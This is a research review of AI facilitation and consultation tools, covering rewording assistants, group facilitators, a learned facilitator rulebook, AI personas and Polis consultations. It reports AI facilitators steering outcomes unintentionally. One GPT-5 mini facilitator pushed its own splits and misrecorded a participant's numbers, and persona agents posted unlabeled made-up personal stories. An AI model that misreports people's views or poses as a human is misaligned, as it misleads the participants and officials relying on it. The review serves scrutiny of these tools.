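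Unlike participants in the DeepMind experiments, users can change the inputs at any time, including their agent's opinions and rankings, and the site then recalculates the result. But they have to notice a mistake before they can correct it, so the site sends a weekly email highlighting an action that another LLM has flagged as likely to misrepresent them.

Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than opinions based on an interview about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". The comparison included only 33 interview-based opinions, and people who agree to an interview may have more distinctive views. Still, Low and colleagues suspect that the agents were partly expressing the model's assumptions instead of their users' views. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive.

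The team also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using data from ten of the site's deliberations, with two LLMs as judges. No method was best at both representing the agents' opinions and giving a policymaker something specific to act on.

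## AI facilitators in live group discussions

Unlike the Habermas Machine, some AI systems work within live conversations. They reword messages, summarize the discussion, prompt quiet members, or join as participants.

### Politer arguments about guns

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first large experiments, run in October 2022. The researchers paired 1,574 people with partners who disagreed with them about gun regulation in the United States. In a random subset of the chats, one of the two people had an assistant that ran on GPT-3.

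The assistant held back that person's message and offered three rewordings. It used three techniques: repeating the other person's main point back to them, acknowledging their view as legitimate without agreeing with it, and plain politeness. The writer could send one of the rewordings, edit it, or keep the original. The assistant stepped in on the first message of more than four words and then at every other turn, up to four times. Participants accepted two-thirds of its suggestions, 1,798 out of 2,742. (The analysis of wording covers only 899 replaced messages, exactly half of 1,798, so the acceptance rate may need correcting.)

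Afterward, participants rated how heard and respected they had felt, and how willing they were to respect people who disagree with them about guns. The published version, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), reports that the assistant improved the conversation for the partner who did not have it. The assistant also made both people more willing to let political opponents argue their case. Their positions on gun policy did not change, and the reworded messages covered the same topics as the originals.

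Only 44 percent of participants were in a chat that ran to its full length. To estimate the effect of the full treatment, Argyle and colleagues compared the full-length chats with control chats that lasted as long. That comparison is fair only if the rewordings did not influence who stayed.

Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, found a similar result with a different method. They used an LLM to vary the tone, reasons and willingness to compromise in political messages, then studied the replies. Combined, these elements made a high-quality reply about 1.6 to 2 times as likely. They also made people more open to other viewpoints, again without changing their political attitudes.

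AI can apparently improve how people argue without changing their opinions. It is less clear what the partners in the chats about guns were responding to. A sentence like "I can see you care a lot about this issue" may make its reader feel understood, but a sender with the assistant only had to click on it. The survey measured whether partners felt understood, which doesn't show whether the senders had understood them.

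### Dividing real money among charities

Unlike the gun chats, the charity experiment required groups to make decisions. Its 879 participants, in 293 groups of three, divided $7,200 among nine charities. Each group held three five-minute discussions, on a different set of three charities each time. Members set their own splits before and after every discussion.

Parisi and colleagues ran two studies. The first, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, all with the same short instruction to help the group reach consensus. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared two facilitation strategies with no facilitator. The summarization facilitator recapped people's views and suggested next steps. The principles facilitator spoke only when it detected one of six problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing before anyone had given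 reasons. Both had instructions to be neutral and to introduce no ideas of their own.

| Second study | No facilitator | Summarization | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement score (0–100 scale) | 7.1 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Human messages per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Unevenness of turns (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "Felt heard" rating (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Share for Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

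Neither strategy significantly raised agreement, but there was little room for improvement because more than half of the groups without a facilitator already ended with a perfect agreement score. Strangers who have five minutes to allocate someone else's money tend to compromise quickly.

Parisi and colleagues label their analysis of the shift away from the women's fund exploratory. They chose the sample size to detect changes in consensus, not in what each charity received. With nine charities and two strategies, there were 18 differences, so one or two might look significant by chance. But both results for the women's fund had p-values below 0.001, which chance would rarely produce even in 18 attempts. The main statistical worry is that members of a group usually ended with nearly identical numbers, so a test that counted them as three independent people would overstate the certainty.

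The researchers also found that Gemini raised the share for the International Fund for Animal Welfare in the first study. That evidence is weaker because every group in the first study had a facilitator, so the unfacilitated groups used for comparison came from the second study, which recruited its participants separately.

### How a summary could move the result

Parisi and colleagues think that unusual proposals in particular became anchors when a facilitator restated them. Suppose two members want to give the women's fund 40 percent and the third wants to give it 10. In an ordinary chat, the others might scroll past the 10. A facilitator that lists "40, 40 and 10" and asks about a middle ground makes the 10 a position the group has to accommodate. The group may then settle on 25, below the members' average of 30, even though the facilitator reported every number accurately.

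Some evidence fits this account. The facilitators often restated members' splits when discussing the women's fund, and the shifts were larger for charities whose allocations varied more from person to person. But the summarization facilitator, which did the most restating, shifted allocations to the women's fund less than the principles facilitator did. Anchoring also doesn't explain why allocations to the fund fell on average, unless most of the unusual proposals for it were low. An experiment could test the idea by having one facilitator summarize numbers and another summarize only reasons.

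Steering could also be much cruder. One group in the first study was dividing its money among a rainforest charity, a children's charity and aid to Sudan. The facilitator, GPT-5 mini, began by offering three splits of its own, then kept averaging the members' numbers and asking them to accept the result. Near the end, a participant called Swan wrote "40-40-20" and added that the 20 was for the rainforest, but the facilitator entered 40 for the rainforest and 20 for Sudan. Its proposed compromise gave the rainforest about seven points too many and Sudan about seven too few, and the discussion ended four seconds later. Members who noticed the error could still correct it in their private allocations.

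Nobody seems to have intended these shifts, which makes it harder to say whether they count as manipulation. A shift of a few percentage points matters much less in one small group than across thousands of meetings facilitated by the same model.

### Feeling included

Participants who cared most about how the money was divided had the strongest preference for having a facilitator. People who favored one of the two facilitators mentioned inclusion 196 times when explaining their choice, more than any other reason. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion" because turns were no more evenly shared and people wrote slightly fewer messages.

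That name may be too strong. After each discussion, everyone rated how heard they felt, and the ratings were no higher with a facilitator. Only people explaining why they liked having a facilitator mentioned a sense of inclusion in their comments. Counting turns is also a limited way to measure inclusion. A quiet member who speaks twice and gets a serious answer both times is arguably more included than one who speaks six times and is ignored.

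### A hiring task with a right answer

A facilitator did much better in an experiment where the task had a correct answer. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, November 2026) reported results from 138 groups of three (414 people) who had to choose the best of three candidates for a university job. The task was a "hidden profile," in which no member has enough information to be sure of the best option but the group as a whole does.

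Each candidate had ten attributes, rated average, good or exceptional, and the best candidate was the one rated exceptional on the most attributes. Every member saw the same four attributes, plus two that the others could not see. The table shows the number of exceptional ratings for each candidate in an invented example.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to everyone | 1 | 2 | 2 |
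| Visible only to member 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Visible only to member 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Visible only to member 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Member 1 sees three exceptional ratings for A and two each for B and C, so prefers A. By the same count, member 2 prefers B and member 3 prefers C. If they discuss only what they all know, A looks like the worst candidate. They have to tell one another what they have seen privately to discover that A is clearly the best. Real groups tend not to do this, because they spend most of their time on information that everyone already has.

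The facilitator could intervene in three ways, each aimed at a known weakness of groups. It summarized the discussion when there was too much to keep track of, nudged members who had said little, and played devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. Whenever new messages appeared, GPT-5 scored each intervention from 0 to 100 for how much it would help. If the highest score exceeded 70, it wrote the message. GPT-5 could read the chat but not the candidates' ratings, so it didn't know who the right candidate was.

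Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 percent) unanimously chose the right candidate. When the facilitator addressed the whole group, 26 of 46 (56.5 percent) did, and the result was the same when it messaged each member privately. The difference is statistically significant, but given the margin of error, the benefit could be anywhere from slight to very large. Córdova and colleagues excluded 48 groups, mostly because someone never cast a final vote. They had registered these exclusions in advance.

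A group counted as correct, and earned a bonus, only if all three members voted for the right candidate. Facilitated groups were much more likely to agree unanimously on a candidate, right or wrong. Part of the gain may therefore come from persuading the third member in groups where two had already found the answer. That would still be useful to a hiring committee, but it is a smaller achievement than uncovering an answer nobody had seen.

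Judging by the messages, members seem to have shared somewhat more. Unaided groups revealed an average of 1.7 of the six privately held attributes of the right candidate, and groups with a public facilitator revealed 2.3. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9, not significantly different from unaided groups. But they repeated shared information about half as often and did just as well in the end, though it isn't clear how. Córdova and colleagues suggest that a private message may help a member take seriously a fact that counts against their first choice.

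Participants preferred the public facilitator on seven of eight survey questions. Some of those with a private facilitator disliked that it gave each member different messages. This complaint seems reasonable, even though the different messages didn't affect accuracy. Everyone can see and dispute a public nudge, but a member who receives a private one doesn't know what the system is telling the other two.

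### Pooling facts and settling priorities

In the hiring task, the facilitator could help because one member often knew something that the others needed. Members of the charity groups all had the same information. Any disagreement among them was about whether animals matter more than orphans, which no undisclosed fact would have settled. Parisi and colleagues expect facilitation to have more effect where information is unevenly spread. Córdova and colleagues call it an open question whether their facilitator would help when there is no correct answer.

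Steering is also easier to judge when the task has a right answer. If a facilitator changes which candidate a group chooses, researchers can check whether the new choice is better. But participants had agreed on no standard for judging whether the 5.5-point drop for the women's fund was a mistake or an improvement. Researchers could detect the drop only because other groups discussed the same charity without a facilitator, and a town council running a single consultation won't have that comparison.

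The two experiments differed in other ways too. The hiring groups had far more room to improve, and their facilitator could argue against an emerging agreement, while the charity facilitators could not. Even when a task has a right answer, an LLM may not improve decisions. Córdova and colleagues point to earlier research on a similar task in which an LLM got people to share more information but did not reliably make their decisions more accurate.

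Most real decisions mix the two kinds of task. A school board deciding whether to close a building may have one member who knows the boiler is about to fail and several who disagree about how much a short walk to school is worth. A prompt that gets the first member to speak improves the decision. If the facilitator then presses the others to agree, it may influence a question on which it has nothing to contribute.

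### A facilitator that writes its own rulebook

All the facilitators so far followed instructions written by people. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) described one that had learned its instructions from past conversations. Two members of the team had also worked on the charity study.

First, 432 people in groups of three did three tasks: an open discussion of a policy, a negotiation over money, and a unanimous choice of one charity. AI facilitators ran these sessions, using a different hand-written prompt for each task. An LLM then drew lessons from the transcripts and the participants' comments and ratings. Another component turned the lessons into rules, starting from an empty rulebook. At sampled moments in other conversations, an LLM judge compared what the facilitator would do under the new and previous rulebooks. The facilitator had to cite the rules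 behind each decision, so the system could keep rules that helped and discard ones that did harm. After 30 rounds, the rulebook had 53 rules.

The judge strongly influenced the rulebook. Its first version agreed poorly with human raters and led the system to adopt a rule that the facilitator should speak after a set number of turns, which none of the raters had wanted. Liu and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions until its verdicts matched the majority of a human panel on 80 percent of 50 test cases. The final rules therefore reflect 20 annotators' preferences for how a facilitator should act, as well as the experience of the people in the discussions.

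In live sessions with another 462 people, the learned facilitator spoke 25 percent less often than the hand-written ones. Participants reported less friction (1.42 against 1.60 on a five-point scale) and felt very slightly more comfortable speaking. Group outcomes did not differ significantly. But the comparison was between two successive studies and was not randomized, and people in the second study were more skeptical of AI facilitators from the start. Every group had a facilitator, so the sessions can't show whether either kind was better than none.

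The open discussions were about whether police should use live facial recognition in public, or whether some people on Medicaid, the US health program for people with low incomes, should have to work, study or volunteer to keep it. The facilitators had instructions to stay neutral. In both studies, participants moved toward agreeing with the proposal by an average of 0.15 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to 15 in every 100 people moving up one point. Liu and colleagues describe this as slight. Because there were no unfacilitated groups for comparison, we can't tell how much of the shift came from the facilitator and how much from talking to two other people. The average also doesn't show whether some participants moved further in opposite directions.

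The consent form described the three tasks and the pay but did not mention an AI. Participants learned on a later screen, before the first task, that an AI facilitator would join. They could leave then, but the form had said that only complete submissions would count, so leaving would have cost them the $15 payment.

### What an auditor can check

Liu and colleagues argue that their facilitator can be audited because people can read its rules and it cites the ones it applied for each decision. The software logs these citations even when the facilitator stays silent. An auditor could therefore look for rules that favor agreement, count how often the facilitator used them, and read the conversations where it did.

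One rule that bears directly on the charity results forbids giving groups specific numbers as examples, because these "act as psychological anchors that limit participant agency." GPT-5 mini's opening offer of three splits would have broken this rule, and an auditor could easily have found the violation. Other rules leave more to interpretation. The facilitator should challenge a group that agrees without giving reasons, but it should not look for hidden disagreement in a group that has agreed quickly and enthusiastically. Many groups could fit either description, and no one can predict from the rulebook which one the model will choose.

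A rule may also have little effect in practice. Under the rulebook, the facilitator is supposed to check the details of any agreement and correct errors immediately, but it rarely did so. In the negotiation, agreements whose shares added up to less than the available money rose from 3 of 130 under the hand-written prompts to 12 of 138 under the learned rules. With numbers this small, the increase could be due to chance, but the rule was meant to prevent this kind of mistake. The citations are also the model's own account of its decisions, and may omit what actually led to them.

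The instructions in the charity study were also readable. They told the facilitator to stay neutral and contained no sign of bias against a women's charity. An auditor would have needed the results from groups without a facilitator to detect the shift away from that charity.

### AI agents as members of the discussion

AI agents can also join discussions as ordinary members, without a facilitator's recognizable role. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), 221 marketing students discussed Thanksgiving memories for extra credit in nine online threads over four days in November 2026. Three threads had only human members. Another three each included four generic AI agents, and the last three each included four agents with personas, which had an age, a gender and a writing style modeled on real Reddit users. After every two human comments, one of the agents got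 a chance to post.

Many more students got a reply when AI agents took part. In the human-only threads, 63 percent of students who posted received no reply, compared with 27 percent in the threads with generic agents and 21 percent in those with persona agents. When one student described the year the family dog ate the holiday meal, a generic agent asked whether there had been enough left to save dinner, and the student came back to finish the story. But the share of students who posted more than once hardly changed, at 56 percent without AI and 55 and 58 percent with it. Only students with generic agents felt more heard than those without AI.

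The students' own posts were also more varied in the AI threads. The average similarity between human posts was 0.40 in the human-only threads and about 0.30 in both kinds of AI thread. People in the human-only threads kept returning to football and "Friendsgiving," while those in the AI threads also brought up games, movies and different holidays. This is encouraging, since one might expect AI comments to make a discussion blander. But each condition had only three threads, and a single early comment can set the direction of a whole thread, so the difference could easily depend on a few posts. The topic, Thanksgiving, also gives people little reason to hold back or argue.

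The consent form told all the students, including those in human-only threads, that AI agents might take part. The agents' posts were unlabeled and appeared under invented display names, as everyone else's did. Afterward, between 61 and 66 percent of students in each condition, including the human-only one, thought someone in their thread had been an AI. The general warning therefore made people doubt one another without helping them identify the agents.

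Nearly all of the persona agents' comments (94 percent) used "I" or "my," compared with 7 percent of the generic agents' comments, and many told personal stories. The agents made up these stories, about Thanksgiving for example, just as the Zurich team's accounts made up life stories on Reddit. The students had at least heard beforehand that AI might be present, and it mattered little whether a story about a family dinner was true. But in a discussion of health policy, participants could treat an invented illness as evidence.

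The choice of personas can also change what a group talks about. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this in simulations that continued real Reddit threads with only AI comments. When they made most of the personas in technology threads female, the agents wrote more about usability, maintenance work, job loss and caregiving, although the overall range of ideas stayed the same. An organizer could choose personas to raise concerns that a mostly male forum neglects, or to crowd out a topic. In either case, the views would come from a model's simulation of such people rather than from real people.

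## Government and city consultations run with Polis and AI

Governments have used software to steer public consultations for more than a decade. The best-known program is Polis, which the US-based Computational Democracy Project created and releases as open source. Polis uses ordinary statistics, with no LLM, to look for agreement among people who don't talk to each other. Taiwan's use of Polis made it famous, and in 2025 a county in Kentucky combined it with an AI summarizer from Google.

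### How Polis finds agreement

In a Polis consultation, an organizer poses a question and writes some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on, but nobody can reply to anyone. Audrey Tang, who helped bring Polis to Taiwan and later became the country's digital minister, argues in *AI to Amplify Civic Participation* (2026) that this encourages people to look for language others can live with. Polis co-founder Colin Megill, quoted in *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026), gave a more practical reason for banning replies, saying "It gets you a matrix."

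Polis records votes in a matrix where each row is a participant and each column a statement, with 1 for agree, -1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. It then uses principal component analysis to reduce the columns to the two dimensions that best separate the participants, and groups people who end up close together. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, points out that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data. Many votes are also missing. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analyzed 119 Polis conversations and found that where the list of statements was long and growing, the median participant voted on only 15 percent of the statements available.

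Once it has the groups, Polis can give each statement a "group-informed consensus" score:

score = product over all groups of (1 + agree votes in the group) / (2 + votes cast in the group)

Each fraction is roughly the group's approval rate. The added 1 and 2 pull the fraction toward one half when a statement has few votes, so a single favorable vote doesn't count as unanimous support.

Suppose everyone votes in two groups, one of 80 people and one of 20. Statement A has 76 supporters in the large group and 2 in the small one, so its score is 77/82 × 3/22, or about 0.13. Statement B has 56 supporters in the large group and 14 in the small one, so its score is 57/82 × 15/22, or about 0.47. A has more support overall, 78 percent to B's 70 percent, but B scores far higher because both groups like it. One more supporter in the small group would raise B's score by nearly 7 percent, while one more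 in the large group would raise it by less than 2 percent.

Each member of a small group therefore has much more influence than each member of a large one, which protects minorities but makes the results depend heavily on how people are grouped. Suppose a third statement, C, has 54 supporters in the large group and 13 in the small one. It scores 0.43, a little less than B. Now suppose the software splits the large group of 80 into two groups of 40. B has the support of all 40 people in one half and 16 in the other, while C has 27 supporters in each. B's score falls to 0.27 and C's to 0.28, which puts C ahead even though nobody has changed a vote.

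Polis can sort the same votes into different groups. It updates its groups as votes come in, starting each time from the previous result, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which people voted. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, 42 of 112 conversations had a different number of groups, though neither number is necessarily right. Polis also looks only for two to five groups, so even a public that agrees about nearly everything will usually appear to have factions.

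### Uber in Taiwan

vTaiwan, a process for public consultation on new laws, launched in 2015. Volunteers from Taiwan's civic-technology community g0v built it after a government minister, Jaclyn Tsai, asked them for help. One of its first subjects was Uber, whose drivers were carrying passengers in private cars without taxi licenses while taxi drivers protested.

The Polis conversation ran that summer. Anyone could join, and the organizers did not try to select a representative sample. Participants split at first into supporters and opponents of Uber, but people on both sides backed statements about insurance, registration and better service from ordinary taxis. Officials had agreed to use the widely supported statements as the agenda for a livestreamed meeting with Uber, the taxi associations and the ministries, but had not promised to enact them.

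The proposals then entered what Tang calls "the slower work of regulation." In 2016 the transport ministry created a new class of taxi that passengers could book through an app and that didn't have to be yellow. This matched much of what participants had supported. The government also sharply raised the fines for unlicensed services, and Uber suspended operations in February 2017. It returned two months later in partnership with licensed rental-car companies. The consultation seems to have helped officials find rules that both sides could accept, but it did not end the dispute with Uber.

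Tang says the method is meant to put people, not the government, in control of the conversation. That fairly describes the voting, but officials still decided whether to act on the results.

Some later vTaiwan exercises were much smaller. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes one on AI regulation in December 2024, in which 104 people voted on Polis and 44 self-invited participants attended a workshop in Taipei. The Polis report identified five opinion groups, averaging about 20 people each. At that size, a few late voters could noticeably change the scores.

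### Taiwan's deliberation on online fraud

By early 2024, advertisements with faked celebrity endorsements were luring many people in Taiwan into investment scams. The Ministry of Digital Affairs, which Tang then headed, called a public deliberation on how to respond. It texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and picked about 450 of the volunteers to match the population. They met by video in March, in groups of about ten.

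Software from Stanford University moderated the rooms, managing the queue of speakers and prompting quiet members to talk. Östling, Valtenbergs and Skolmeistere write in *AI in Deliberative Democracy* that Stanford's platform also uses AI to transcribe, translate and summarize discussions and to estimate the quality of what people say. None of the platforms in their survey used AI to check facts.

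Large majorities supported making platforms verify who pays for advertisements and holding platforms responsible for losses from scams. The ministry could put these proposals in a bill but could not promise that the legislature would pass it. In July 2024 the legislature passed an anti-fraud law. It requires large advertising platforms to verify advertisers and can make them share liability for victims' losses if they fail to remove fraudulent ads.

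This deliberation was better designed than the one on Uber because the ministry invited people at random instead of waiting for them to turn up, and the participants talked to one another. It also came when the government was ready to legislate, which probably explains much of its apparent success. A government facing public anger about scams might well have passed a similar law anyway.

### Bowling Green plans for 2050

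Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green, has about 150,000 residents and expects about 240,000 by 2050. Its elected leader, Judge Executive Doug Gorman, started a planning project in 2023 with around 100 community leaders. *How a Kentucky community is using AI*, by Woodruff and Carlson, reports that Jigsaw, the Google unit that built the Perspective classifiers, then approached Gorman and offered to put the planning question to the whole county. The consultation was the county's, but Jigsaw, which had a new tool to try out, had suggested its scale.

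The county, Jigsaw, the local consultancy Innovation Engine and the Computational Democracy Project built a website called "What Could BG Be?" From February 14 to March 17, 2025, anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county could suggest what they wanted to see there over the next 25 years and vote on other people's ideas in Polis. County News' *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning* reports that 7,890 people took part, submitting 3,940 ideas and casting over a million votes. Fewer than 200 people usually attend the county's public meetings.

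Turnout was remarkably high, at roughly one in twenty county residents. Accounts of the project often give it as one in ten Bowling Green residents, but the consultation was open to the whole county. Participants cast about 130 votes each on average, so a typical person saw only a few percent of the ideas. The average idea drew about 250 votes.

Jigsaw's Sensemaker tool, which runs on Google's Gemini models, then processed the results. According to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*, the tool sorted the ideas into 12 topics and about 70 subtopics, measured agreement on each idea, and wrote a public report. This took minutes, and the project team estimated that it saved 28 days of work. StateScoop's *Kentucky city wraps AI project collecting community planning feedback* lists some of the nearly unanimous ideas: bringing in more medical specialists so that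 people don't have to travel to Nashville, preserving historic buildings, and filling empty shops before building new ones.

More than half of the ideas won at least 80 percent agreement. This is weaker evidence than it sounds for the organizers' claim that people agree more than they think. In the conversations Gelauff studied, 82 percent of statements drew more agreement than disagreement. People tend to suggest things that others will like, and they can click "agree" without giving anything up. Nobody in Bowling Green had to choose between a new park and a new bus route, or say which taxes should pay for them. Woodruff and Carlson note that some popular priorities conflict with one another.

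The county handed the results to groups of experts, who are working out what each topic would require. Gorman said the responses had made redevelopment of the riverfront a clear priority, and on that basis the county asked the federal government for money. The county is also considering an amphitheater there. But it had already held many planning sessions about the riverfront, and in a 2018 Polis conversation, residents voted 144 to 3 for a statement in favor of developing downtown and the riverfront. The 2025 results seem mostly to have strengthened an existing plan.

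Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* says that 83 percent of residents surveyed believed the AI-generated report would lead to a better plan. This figure measures perceived legitimacy and comes from the company that supplied the AI. The county was still writing the plan, so nobody could yet compare it with what residents had asked for.

### From a county to the whole country

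The largest successor, a national project called "We the People", did not involve a government. The pollster Scott Rasmussen, who runs the Napolitan Institute, worked on it with Jigsaw, and KET's *"What Could BG Be" Goes Nationwide* describes it as inspired by Bowling Green. Its first conversation, about freedom and equality, had 2,409 participants, with at least five from every congressional district. Rasmussen said the organizers chose them at random and made the national sample representative by age, race, party and other characteristics. This was an improvement on Bowling Green, where participants selected themselves.

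AI had a larger part in this project than in Bowling Green, where residents voted on statements that other residents had written. It asked participants follow-up questions about their answers, which ran to more than 1.6 million words by the Napolitan Institute's count (2025). It also used everyone's conversations to generate the propositions that participants voted on, according to Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*. Like the Habermas Machine, the system therefore controlled which wordings people could endorse. Jigsaw reports that over 90 percent of participants felt the summary represented their opinions.

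The institute published a declaration of 27 shared American ideals ahead of the country's 250th birthday in July 2026. Power 107's *AI polling* quotes Rasmussen's conclusion that the United States is "a 10-10-80 nation", in which only small minorities on the left and right reject the founding ideals. But most Americans would probably have endorsed freedom and equality in any decade, even when they disagreed bitterly about what those ideals required. No public body had asked for the declaration or promised to use it.

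Public bodies have adopted similar methods. Tang describes how Engaged California, a program of the state's Office of Data and Innovation, invited government workers to discuss how to make their organizations more efficient. These workers know the subject well but may hesitate to criticize their employer.

### What organizers mean by consensus

Connor became interested in Polis after hearing from Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city. The association had tried Polis once and given it up. The software had reported consensus, but he could find "no substantive connections between the statements" and doubted that it was consensus. He thought consensus required people to discuss a matter in person.

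This is one organizer's experience, and Connor found no similar public complaint. The rest of the research draws on the developers' talks and papers, press coverage, and data from past conversations. Connor did not observe any consultations. Connor argues from these sources that the developers have changed the meaning of consensus from something people achieve by talking to a pattern that already exists in their opinions and that a computer can reveal.

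De la Rive Box's complaint also has some basis in arithmetic. If five people vote on five proposals and each person rejects a different one, every proposal wins 80 percent approval, but a plan combining these "consensus" proposals would leave everyone with one proposal they had voted against. Polis reports agreement on one statement at a time, so its results cannot show whether a community would accept the statements as a package.

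Some lists are less disconnected, and a city council could have worked with the one from Bowling Green's 2018 conversation. Connor prints the ten statements that had the highest ratio of agreement to disagreement. Five were about cable or internet service, two were about traffic, and two were about reducing the influence of developers and of officials with conflicts of interest.

*Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that the most widely approved statements are often less relevant, so methods for finding common ground should look for high approval on the issues that matter in a discussion. Polis records whether people agree with a statement but not how much they care about it.

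LLMs could make this worse. In a 2023 experiment, the Computational Democracy Project and Anthropic gave the 2018 comments to Claude, Anthropic's LLM, and asked it to summarize them and then write new statements likely to win consensus. One result was "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community." Residents had complained about price gouging and had asked officials to abstain from votes on projects they were connected to. Claude's statements mentioned neither, and mostly described what "we" should do instead of what the local government should do.

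Connor calls the likely result an "illusion of consensus", in which people appear to agree, but on nothing specific enough to act on. The experiment is only modest evidence for this, because the researchers never showed the statements to residents, the model is now several generations old, and it worked from its own summary, which had already dropped the details. Still, the model was told to write whatever people would agree to, and a better model could follow that instruction by writing vague statements more skillfully.

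### Who takes part

The Bowling Green organizers worked hard to reach people who don't normally attend public meetings. Volunteers visited soup kitchens, flea markets, international grocery stores and the line at the motor vehicle office, and libraries lent iPads. This probably produced a wider range of participants than any town hall, but it doesn't make them representative, because people still chose whether to take part.

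Östling and colleagues treat this as a matter of legitimacy. They adopt the view that a deliberation should be open to the people its outcome will affect and represent them in a balanced way, through either a representative sample or the groups concerned. Taiwan's fraud deliberation and "We the People" came closer to this standard. Even there, people who answer a text message from a ministry may trust government more than those who ignore it.

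An open consultation can also inform a smaller assembly. In Austria in 2022, more than 5,000 people took part in five Polis conversations that ran alongside a national climate assembly and supplied it with input. The assembly could then discuss how the popular statements fitted together, which Polis voters could not do.

Polis identifies people by a browser cookie so that they can join without registering, so someone who switches devices or clears their cookies can count as two people. Gelauff excluded two conversations from the analysis because of doubts about the integrity of their votes. Unreliable votes may not matter much when the question is whether a town needs more parks, but they would if a developer's permit depended on the answer.

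Some of the people with the most at stake cannot take part. Warren County was planning for roughly 90,000 additional residents, most of whom have not yet moved there or been born. Existing residents who dislike new housing could vote against it, but nobody could vote on behalf of its future occupants.

### Who controls the agenda

Participants in Polis write most of the statements, but the organizer has much control over which ones they see. In Gelauff's data, organizers wrote a median of 23 statements before opening a conversation. About half of the conversations used strict moderation, which hides each new statement until the organizer approves it. Organizers rejected about 45 percent of the statements participants submitted, although a few very large conversations account for much of that figure. Polis does not tell participants what happened to their statements.

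An organizer could use these powers to remove criticism, but Gelauff found little sign that this was common. Rejected statements that had already received votes drew more passes than others, but not significantly more disagreement, which suggests that many were unclear or off topic. This evidence doesn't cover statements that organizers rejected before anyone could vote on them.

The software also affects which statements participants see. Since 2018, its designers have intended it to favor statements that earlier voters agreed with and that separate the groups. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with is 121 times as likely to come up next as one that everyone disagreed with, if they are otherwise alike. An idea can thus disappear after a few people reject it, before anyone who might have supported it sees it.

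From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug switched this preference off, and Polis chose statements with equal probability. Organizers in those months probably didn't know that they were steering participants differently from how the designers had intended. Gelauff found the bug by reading the public source code, and it would have been much harder to catch in a closed system.

AI summaries add another layer of control, because officials are far more likely to read a report than 3,940 ideas. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that such summaries are never neutral and should preserve disagreement, let readers trace each claim back to what people said, and be open to challenge by the people they represent.

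### What officials do with the results

Gordon (2026), in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, draws on almost two decades of helping local governments consult the public. In Gordon's experience, officials reliably collect people's views but seldom act on them, because they gain politically from holding the meeting and little from analyzing what people said. Sensemaker makes the analysis much cheaper but does not give officials a reason to act on it.

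Consultation can also become a way of mobilizing support. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, created an Office of Mass Engagement in January 2026 and asked people to judge the office by whether engagement changed outcomes. Tang complains that the office has so far mainly brought residents to hearings and rallied them behind the mayor's priorities.

Taiwan made the clearest commitment in these cases. In 2015, its officials agreed in advance to discuss the statements that had support across the groups, and anyone could check whether they did. Warren County committed more loosely to using the results in its plan, and Gorman said the aim was to put as many of the ideas as possible into practice.

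Around 2,000 ideas passed the 80 percent mark, far more than the county can afford, so it has a great deal of freedom to choose among them. It could build only the projects it already favored and truthfully say that residents had overwhelmingly supported all of them. If it published its reasons for passing over other popular ideas, residents could dispute those reasons.

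## Objections from democratic theory to steering groups toward agreement

Polis, the Habermas Machine and Community Notes all treat agreement between divided people as a success. Many democratic theorists doubt that it is one, including Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher after whom DeepMind named the Habermas Machine. Designers could meet some of the objections with modest changes, but others would apply to any system that tries to bring a divided group together.

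### Agreement for reasons and agreement as an effect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes his distinction between two ways in which people influence each other. In communicative action, people make claims that others are free to accept or reject. The speaker implicitly guarantees that the claim is true, sincere and right by shared norms, and offers to give reasons if asked. In strategic action, the speaker chooses words for the effect they will have. One of Habermas's examples is someone who tells a story late in the evening to keep a guest from leaving. The story may be true, but the plan fails if the guest realizes why it is being told.

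In Habermas's theory, an agreement has force because each side has accepted the other's reasons and the obligations that come with them. Suppose Ana persuades Ben that 16-year-olds should be allowed to vote by telling him that many of them pay income tax. If Ben later learns that hardly any do, he can demand a better reason from Ana or change his mind.

Now suppose Ben reads the same tax argument in a statement from the Habermas Machine. He sees this statement because a model predicted that his group would rank it above 15 other drafts. If the model had predicted a better ranking for a draft with a worse argument, Ben would have seen that draft instead. If the tax argument turns out to be false, there may be no one in the group who made it and has to answer for it.

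This doesn't make Ben's agreement worthless. He could judge the argument for himself, and he knew an algorithm had written it, so he was not in the guest's position. Human mediators also choose words that both sides will accept. But a high endorsement rate doesn't show that people accepted a text for reasons any of them would defend to the others.

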